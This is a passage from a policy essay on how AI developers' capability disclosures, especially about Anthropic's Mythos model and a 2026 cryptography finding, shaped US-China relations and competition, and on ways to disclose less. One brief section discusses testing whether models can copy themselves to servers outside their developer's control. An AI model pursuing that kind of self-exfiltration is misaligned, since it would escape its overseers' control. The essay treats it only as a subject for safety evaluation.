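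This is close to the reaction that critics of disclosure fear, since a prominent person in a rival country learned of a dangerous ability and called for his country to match it. But Zhou's company sells cybersecurity, so he gains if China spends more on it. He also said Mythos had made finding flaws a hundred times faster. The Firefox test showed a similar increase, about ninetyfold, from 2 exploits to 181, but it measured how well models exploit flaws in one browser, not how fast they find them.

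In early August, several outlets reported that Chinese officials were privately anxious about Mythos. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026), OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* and The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* give much the same account, which The Standard attributes to Bloomberg, so they amount to one report based on unnamed people. The officials feared that the United States could use such models as offensive weapons, and asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. According to The Standard, Beijing had no immediate plans to act against American developers but was preparing countermeasures, such as sanctions, in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies first.

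In September, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, said something similar on the record. Writing in a government journal, he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. His list of six AI risks began with threats to China's political system, such as rumours written by AI, rather than with cyber attacks.

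The Chinese government evidently believed the cyber disclosure and was worried, partly because Chinese companies couldn't use the model. If Anthropic had published the same results and let those companies use the model defensively, Zhou and the officials would have had one complaint instead of two. But Anthropic would also have been giving a possible weapon to a country it accuses of cyber attacks.

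### Self-improving AI and the "cruel arms race"

Chinese developers were interested in self-improving AI before Anthropic published anything about Mythos. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described them as seeking to close a gap with the United States. It cites Luo Fuli, the lead developer of Xiaomi's AI model, who predicted at a state-backed technology forum in March that no AI trend would matter more in the coming year than "self-evolution". She said developers could already see a practical way to achieve it. Anthropic's June figures may have since made the subject more urgent in China.

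Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai published a response to the June essay within two weeks. They repeated its figures and argued that these showed investors how advanced Anthropic was, three days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. On their reading, Anthropic was displaying its strength while advising competitors to slow down. They also wrote that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to match the model's 52-fold speed-up. Anthropic had given that estimate for a fourfold speed-up, so the error made the model seem less capable than Anthropic had reported.

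Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that runs AI models on chips, predicted in a blog post on 13 September that AI would match his work within a year. He reasoned that if he stopped, other companies would build such AI and end his career anyway, so he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". Zhang (2026) translates the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* and reports that Chinese readers overwhelmingly supported him.

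Liu describes the logic of a race well, but his reasons have little to do with a safety paper. He cites automation, competition among companies in general, and his fear that Anthropic or OpenAI would keep the best AI for a few people. He also compares Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first, which suggests a very high level of enmity (e). The essay records a change in his mood, but he was already working at DeepSeek and planned to stay.

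Zhang also found Chinese commenters dismissing warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as alarmism. Together with the Fudan analysis, this suggests that Chinese readers believed much of what Anthropic said about its capabilities but doubted its motives for warning about them. This is bad for safety because a rival who believes only the capability claims has a reason to hurry but no new reason to be careful. Many people outside China also had doubts. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* covered sceptics of the June essay, and Fudan University quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thought the essay mostly showed faster programming under human supervision.

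### Talks, testing and safety rules

The United States and China held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and did not follow it up. On 24 April 2026, 17 days after the Mythos announcement, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when President Trump met President Xi in Beijing. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, argues that Mythos was an important reason. The article says that if Washington delays its own developers with safety reviews, it will want Beijing to do the same, and if it restricts access to dangerous models, it will not want criminals to get equivalents from China.

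On this account, the disclosure first changed minds in the publisher's own government. The race models can't represent this because they treat the developer and its state as one player. However, the evidence for this account is mostly timing. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) quotes an official who wanted to use the meeting to see whether the two countries should have a channel on AI, but the summit itself could explain that interest, since leaders who are about to meet need something to agree on. AI played a small part in the Beijing summit. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that China announced an AI dialogue afterwards, but that the United States had issued no similar statement a week later.

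On 30 August, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that before substantive talks could begin, the United States had to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules (Bloomberg, *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, 2026). This may have been a way to stall, but a rival that thought American disclosure was harming it would be unlikely to ask for more.

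The U.S. and Chinese governments reached an agreement during Xi's visit to the United States in late September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported the White House's version, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) added that the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence".

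This is only weak evidence that disclosure calms a race, since neither government promised to slow anything down. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel points out that both sides may want to talk without acting, and that during the 2023 spy balloon incident the Chinese military didn't answer the American defence secretary's call on a crisis line. He also polled 13 experts on possible topics for dialogue. The seven former US officials among them gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. These were nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software, which is much of what Project Glasswing does. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the result suggests that a disclosure can give the two governments something to cooperate on.

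China also published new safety guidance in September, a day after Chen's article. Its AI governance framework now focuses on autonomous agents and robots, and lists loss of control as a core risk. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) traces this concern to the framework's 2024 and 2025 versions, so a 2026 edition was likely even without Mythos. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for dangerous capabilities also date from 2025. There is no good evidence that Mythos led Chinese developers to test their own models more.

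### What else Beijing was reacting to

On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published a policy paper urging Washington to tighten chip controls and keep a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Liang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed". Their newspaper, the state-run Science and Technology Daily, accused the company of lobbying to weaken its competitors. On 12 September, Amodei called in an essay for a global slowdown and cooperation with China, but also for continued limits on the chips China can buy. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" the next day, and the Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering" the day after that, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

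The table compares how quickly people in China responded in public to each publication.

| Anthropic's publication | Public response in China | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos's cyber abilities, 7 April | Zhou calls for a Chinese Mythos | 11 weeks |
| Mythos's cyber abilities, 7 April | The state security minister names it as a risk | About 5 months |
| Policy paper on China, 14 May | Science and Technology Daily attacks it | 16 days |
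| AI improving itself, 4 June | Fudan analysts question its motives | 13 days |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Global Times and the Foreign Ministry condemn it | 1 to 2 days |

Beijing's angriest statements came quickly, in response to demands to restrict China. Speed is an imperfect measure of concern, because the Foreign Ministry answers journalists' questions every working day and intelligence services don't announce what worries them. Chinese officials could have been alarmed by Mythos in April without saying so for months. But the content of the statements also suggests that they were a reaction to the proposed restrictions, since neither the ministry nor the Global Times objected to a test result.

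Other news made Mythos look more like a weapon than Anthropic's documents had. On 5 June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use the model and design offensive cyber operations. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* presumed that the targets were China and Iran. The order cutting off foreigners came a week later. Zhou knew all of this when speaking in late June, as did the officials who worried in August. A leak about the NSA would have frightened Beijing even if Anthropic had never published an exploit count, although Beijing did learn from the count how good the weapon was.

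The hostility also predates Mythos. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* quotes a Chinese outlet describing Anthropic as a long-standing promoter of the "China AI threat narrative", in coverage of the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. In September, American agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models through "distillation", or training a model on another model's outputs. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, captured Beijing's difficulty by asking what safety cooperation would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

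### Whether anything changed besides words

China's restrictions on chip purchases suggest that Mythos did not convince Beijing that the next six months would decide everything, since buying more chips would have been an obvious way to speed up. In December 2025, Trump had signalled that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China. Five or six weeks after the Mythos announcement, CSIS reported that apparently none had arrived, because the Chinese Communist Party was restricting purchases. According to Fudan University, Trump said in May that China wanted to develop its own chips. China may have been preparing for a long race in which it needs its own suppliers.

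*Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), a trade press article, describes Chinese security firms and universities building AI agents and training specialists for both defence and attack. That would be a real change of plans if the description is accurate and the work began after April. Budget figures would be much stronger evidence of such a change than a trade article's use of the word "mobilize".

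Also in June, a Chinese company and a Japanese one each claimed to have a cybersecurity model as powerful as Mythos. *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026) relays the claim from the Times of India and links it to the American order two weeks earlier that had cut off foreign customers' access to Anthropic's models. Strategic rivalry with the United States doesn't explain the launch by the Japanese company, Sakana AI, and both companies had customers to win. Neither is likely to have built such a model from scratch in the 12 weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so both had probably begun the work before it. The disclosure may still have led them to compare their models with Mythos.

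Showing that Mythos made Chinese developers faster would require knowing how fast they would have progressed without it. In the spring, Amodei thought China might be six to twelve months behind Mythos. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about seven months, and the US government's testing body put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Geopolitechs. On Amodei's estimate, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos was due between October 2026 and April 2027 even without the disclosure, so only a much earlier one would suggest that the disclosure mattered. By the end of the year, the best Chinese open-weight models were still some months behind.

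A slower reaction could still be under way. New data centres take longer than eight months to build, and military budgets and the internal schedules of Chinese laboratories are not public. The events of 2026 are therefore much stronger evidence against a fast, visible Chinese surge caused by Mythos than against a quiet decision to spend more.

### Rival firms in the United States

Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all American competitors of Anthropic, joined Project Glasswing and could use Mythos Preview themselves, so they didn't have to rely on Anthropic's documents. For them, the restricted release was a form of cooperation with a competitor, and it gave them more information than any system card would.

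OpenAI was less friendly, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Fudan University. OpenAI published its own policy proposals on 2 June and Google released its Gemma 4 12B model on 3 June, both before Anthropic's essay came out. These dates don't support the Fudan analysts' view that the early June releases are evidence that competitors ignored Anthropic's interest in a pause. The clearest case of a company releasing a powerful model after the essay is Anthropic itself, which did so five days later.

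It is unclear whether rivals brought releases forward because of Mythos. OpenAI had GPT-5.5-Cyber by September, when Chen named it. But Anthropic said in June that the ability that had worried the US government was already widely available, including from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, OpenAI had been close behind all along, and nine weeks is very little time to respond to a rival's announcement. Anthropic loosened its restrictions on 6 October, when it opened its best models to qualified security professionals through a programme with three levels of access. Better safeguards could explain that change, as could fear of losing customers to less restrictive competitors.

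In September, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, as Axios later reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The disclosures of April and June may have helped by showing every company how close the danger was. But fear among employees and the public gave chief executives reason to support a slowdown regardless of what a competitor had published. Hundreds of the companies' employees had asked for a slower pace in July, and in September the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had, in Zhang's words, put "actual fear" into mainstream American society.

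Their support also had no visible effect on the pace. The internal models that Kaplan later disclosed gained 10.5 points on Anthropic's capability index between August and November. That is at least as fast as the earlier rate of 29 points a year, even if almost four months separated the first model from the last. Anthropic had always made a slowdown conditional on others joining in, so outsiders can't tell from this pace whether it was waiting for its rivals or never meant to slow down.

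One response is easier to attribute to a safety disclosure because it was a direct reply. After OpenAI published its pretraining loss, Kaplan published Anthropic's.

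## How experts and publishers decide what to reveal

Kaplan chose which of Anthropic's figures to publish in his reply to OpenAI. Countries face a similar choice when they decide which kinds of AI safety work they can share with a rival, and two groups of researchers have written detailed advice on it. Both groups wrote for people planning international cooperation, but they sort safety work by what it reveals, so their reasoning is also relevant to publication.

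### What experts think is safe to share

Bucknall and colleagues rated the risks in four areas of safety research where rivals such as the United States and China might cooperate. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are written standards and best practices, including safety frameworks. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations are methods of testing what a model can do. The table gives their ratings.

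| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

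Protocols do best because a standard mostly records what both sides already know. Verification does nearly as well because the two sides can agree in advance which facts to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre might notice how its security works, and developing verification hardware together could mean sharing secrets about existing chips.

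Evaluations and infrastructure are more likely to expose secrets. A good test of whether a model can help with a cyber attack or a biological weapon draws on specialist knowledge, which sharing the test could reveal. Rivals could avoid this problem by working on tests for false or biased answers instead. Building shared infrastructure may require a country to describe its existing systems, though general testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, probably doesn't carry this risk.

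The ratings leave out most of what a rival would look for in a system card. Bucknall and colleagues define "other secrets" as information about strategic technologies other than AI, so a model's large lead over its competitors hardly counts. When they discuss making capabilities visible, they mostly treat it as an advantage. Verifiable audits could build trust in what a state reports about its own systems, and shared computers could make it easier to notice a rival approaching a decisive capability. They also rate sharing test methods, while a system card mainly contains results. Their caution about evaluations is therefore a poor argument for withholding test scores.

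Guest and Williams identify topics that experts can discuss with less risk of revealing capabilities. These include company safety practices, national regulation, possible international agreements, ways to stop dangerous AI spreading to other countries, and how a catastrophe might happen. Limiting these talks to public information often makes discussion of the risks less productive, because participants can't mention what they have seen in unreleased models.

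Even advice about testing can reveal a developer's capabilities. If a participant explains how to test a model that can work unsupervised for several days, the others may conclude that the participant's company has such a model, since nobody else would have needed to learn how.

Guest and Williams recommend three technical subjects where research is unlikely to make models much more useful: keeping AI systems safe when they interact, discouraging them from seeking power, and detecting abnormal behaviour. Choosing these subjects does more to prevent the spread of capabilities than to keep information about a developer's systems private, because a method that depends on the details of a particular system can reveal something about that system even if it would not help anyone build a better one.

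They also separate tests for offensive abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons, from tests for evasive ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server outside its developer's control. Testers often prompt or train a model to bring out the ability being tested, so instructions for testing an offensive ability are partly instructions for producing it. A rival would find it harder to turn an evasive model against another country than one with offensive abilities. But tests of whether a model can replicate itself may help developers build more capable agents.

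A country might prefer that its rivals not know their own offensive capabilities, because this would make it harder for them to plan to use those capabilities. In the race models, this resembles a move from private information to no information, which never raises the risk of disaster. But a developer that can't measure a dangerous ability will struggle to guard against it, and the models leave this out.

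The ratings in both papers are reasoned judgements that neither group tested, for instance by asking analysts to estimate a developer's capabilities before and after reading a document. The papers aren't fully independent either. Bucknall and colleagues drew on Guest and Williams, and one of the 22 Bucknall authors, Robert Trager, also co-wrote the race model that includes luck. The differences in the ratings are also small. Verification beats evaluations by only half a step in three columns and ties in the fourth. Guest and Williams don't settle how much benefit is worth giving up to prevent a leak, which is the hardest part of a publisher's decision.

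### The cryptography announcement

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how much to reveal about flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December, after telling the US government about the flaws and consulting it on what to disclose and when. They wrote that researchers at each company had found the flaws separately while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers.

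The companies still disclosed a capability. A rival could learn that unreleased models at two companies had helped find new flaws in widely used cryptography, so the result was probably not a fluke. The recommended remedy also narrows a rival's search, because if switching to post-quantum standards solves the problem, the flaws presumably lie in the kinds of cryptography that those standards replace.

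Announcing a capability can lead rivals to develop it, even if the methods stay secret, because knowing that it is possible can make the search worthwhile. Suppose a search costs $10 million and a discovery is worth $100 million. A laboratory that thinks it has a 5% chance of success expects to gain only $5 million, so it doesn't try. If the announcement raises its estimate to 30%, it expects to gain $30 million and starts looking.

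Withholding the dates helps limit what rivals learn about the companies' capabilities. For example, a rival that knew a model had found the flaws in August could estimate how much further the companies had got by December. Withholding the methods mainly protects people who still depend on the old cryptography.

Anthropic had been much more open about earlier discoveries. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named two algorithms that researchers had attacked with the help of Mythos Preview, HAWK, a post-quantum scheme for digital signatures, and a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods that includes some post-quantum schemes. Anthropic and outside experts agreed that the papers would have no real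 short-term effect on such systems, according to 凤凰网科技's *多家AI企业取得密码学新发现，美国国家安全局警告：构成“重大威胁”* (2026).

Anthropic seems to have decided how much to reveal based mainly on whether an attacker could use the information. If it had mainly worried about what rivals would learn about its models, it would have had reason to be vague in July too.

### A week of rumours

The public first heard of the new flaws from the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency warned that discoveries by AI companies posed a major threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the agency and two other government bodies wrote that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Neither statement identified the systems or the companies. Even so, *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing* (Alspach, 2026) reports that security experts said the disclosure made it more plausible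 that AI would speed up the discovery of flaws before powerful quantum computers arrive.

Rumours were already spreading. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague posts by employees and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that some people thought AI was close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether answers that are easy to check are also easy to find. Cryptocurrencies plunged, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

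Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, notes that by 5 December the Financial Times had reported that the two companies were behind the discoveries. The joint statement therefore revealed less than it would have a week earlier. It may also have corrected some overestimates of what AI could do, since readers who had feared the collapse of all encryption learned that the new standards were unaffected.

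In *今日视点丨针对近期AI进展对加密技术的可能影响，美政企两界密集发声*, 胡 (2026), a reporter for China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, noticed that US agencies had written about "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural, and concluded that several companies had made several findings. The joint statement confirmed that at least two companies were involved. 胡 also quoted Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. When someone asked on social media which systems were affected, Prince advised assuming that everything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of cryptography, was affected. The developers had not named either kind. According to Bloomingbit, however, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

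In *在密码安全的岔路口，别让AI“误入歧途”*, the same reporter, 胡 (2026), compared disclosing such findings to telling a patient about a serious illness, where bluntness may cause panic and vagueness may cause misunderstanding. The commentary criticised the American approach for feeding rumours. It cited Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who thought companies should avoid vague hints and publish results as ordinary open science unless the results were too dangerous. 胡 did not call for China to match the American models, but two days after the statement, it was too soon to tell whether Chinese laboratories would change their plans.

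Secrecy about the methods also made the claim hard to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that researchers who have completely broken a scheme can simply send others the code. Subtler attacks may need a formal proof, and experts have to check that it proves the right thing. In December, outsiders had neither code nor proofs. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. But *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

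The companies' own behaviour is further evidence. They brought forward their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and they would probably not do that much work just for publicity.

The public needed some warning, however vague. Adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a slow upgrade gives them more to read. American and British authorities had been aiming to finish upgrading by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Suppressing the research would have left the flaws in place. The cryptographer Matt Blaze (2026) had made a similar point about Anthropic's work on 30 November, writing that cryptography improves through inconvenient discoveries, whether people or machines make them.

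Telling one government first could increase enmity with others. The NSA protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones, so other countries may suspect it of keeping the methods for its own use, even if it only wants to fix the problem.

### What developers must publish and may remove

Developers have less freedom over their routine safety reports. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, a large developer must publish a safety framework. It must also publish a transparency report on each new frontier model that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require individual test scores or the model's size.

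SB 53 lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed information for five years.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies share more of the detail with officials alone. Companies publish summaries of their reports to the AI Office only where necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. They can remove from these summaries sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective.

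Neither text lists the danger of a race as a reason for withholding information. A developer that wanted to hide a model's abilities for that reason would have to cite another one, such as trade secrecy. That might often work, because keeping competitors from learning about an unreleased model has commercial value. SB 53's redaction rules apply only to documents that developers publish to comply with the law, so they don't cover Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment of the company's research speed.

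A redaction can also draw attention to what it hides, as the sentence missing from one edition of the Smyth Report apparently did. If a developer removes two pages about cyber attacks and cites national security, a rival learns where to look. Removing the same kinds of detail from every report would reveal less, because readers mostly treat missing information as bad news when they expected the developer to disclose it.

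### Five ways to reveal less

Publishers can choose between several compromises, which differ in what they hide from rivals and what they cost everyone else.

| Option | What a rival still learns | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the test method but no result | Which abilities worry the developer, and perhaps how to bring them out | Any idea of how the model did |
| Publish the verdict but no score | Which side of a threshold the model is on | The means to check the developer's judgement |
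| Publish everything after a delay | Where the developer was some months ago | Time to prepare |
| Give the details only to an auditor or regulator | The public conclusion, and anything that leaks | Direct access to the evidence |
| All developers adopt safeguards early | Little about any one model | Some harmless uses, and the cost of the safeguards |

Publishing a test method without its results reveals less about a developer's capabilities but can help those capabilities spread. Bucknall and colleagues point out that tests often include techniques for getting the best performance from a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress towards it.

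A developer that publishes a verdict without a score reveals little until a model crosses the threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, the threshold is 80, and a rival considers every score equally likely. If the rival learns that the model is below the threshold, the score could be anywhere in a range of 80 points, but if the model is above it, the range is only 20. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Rivals could learn from the verdict alone that OpenAI had a very capable model, so withholding the scores could hide only how far past the threshold it was.

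Delaying publication can make news about capabilities out of date by the time it appears. In November, a three-month delay would have been about long enough to hide how far Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of Fable 5.2. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, longer delays make restraint harder. A delay also withholds a warning from the public, which matters most when people need time to protect themselves, as they do with encryption.

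Giving the details to an auditor or regulator keeps them from rivals while letting someone check the developer's claims. The December announcement worked roughly like this, since the US government knew much more than the public. This helps everyone else more if the auditor can publish its own conclusions. METR could publish its conclusions after studying Anthropic, but the US government's testing body has reportedly been ordered to stop. Even then, a rival government may not believe an American auditor.

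If all developers adopt the same safeguards as a precaution, outsiders can learn little from them about any one developer's models. Similarly, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, jointly backed the switch to post-quantum cryptography on 2 December. Nobody could tell from that statement alone which of them had found the flaws, although the Financial Times reported the answer the next day. Common safeguards also fall under protocols, the area Bucknall and colleagues consider easiest to share. The main drawback of using them everywhere is that customers of developers with harmless models also have requests blocked.

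For most unreleased models, the best compromise seems to be for the developer to publish its verdict on whether the model is dangerous and give full access to an auditor who can publish. The public learns what the developer thinks and whether an informed outsider agrees, while rivals get few details they could use. This works less well when people need the details to protect themselves, for example to fix a particular flaw in their software.

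### Secrecy and scrutiny

All these options except the common safeguards give a developer more room to hide its mistakes. A company can claim that the text it removed would have helped its competitors, as Anthropic did about its cuts to METR's report, and readers can't judge the claim without seeing the text. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to catch what a developer has not admitted, as Cotra did with Anthropic's threshold for accelerating AI research.

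Defenders of selective secrecy can reply that evidence can be scrutinized without being shown to every competitor, as long as a competent outsider sees all of it and is free to object in public. The outsider should also be able to say whether the redactions are justified and whether the published conclusions hold up against the full evidence. SB 53 requires developers to keep the information they redact, so investigators can examine it later if they suspect that a developer abused its right to redact.

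This is a good reply when the auditor is independent, but a single auditor can miss errors that many readers would notice. An auditor that needs the developer's permission to return may also hesitate to complain about its last visit.

Some reasons for secrecy deserve more trust than others. Anyone able to use a method for breaking encryption could do serious harm with it, so there is a strong case for withholding it until people have switched to safer systems. The claim that publishing a test score would make a race more dangerous depends on several uncertain steps, including how rivals would respond. A developer that withholds a score for this reason should have to explain which rival would act on the score and what that rival could do differently.
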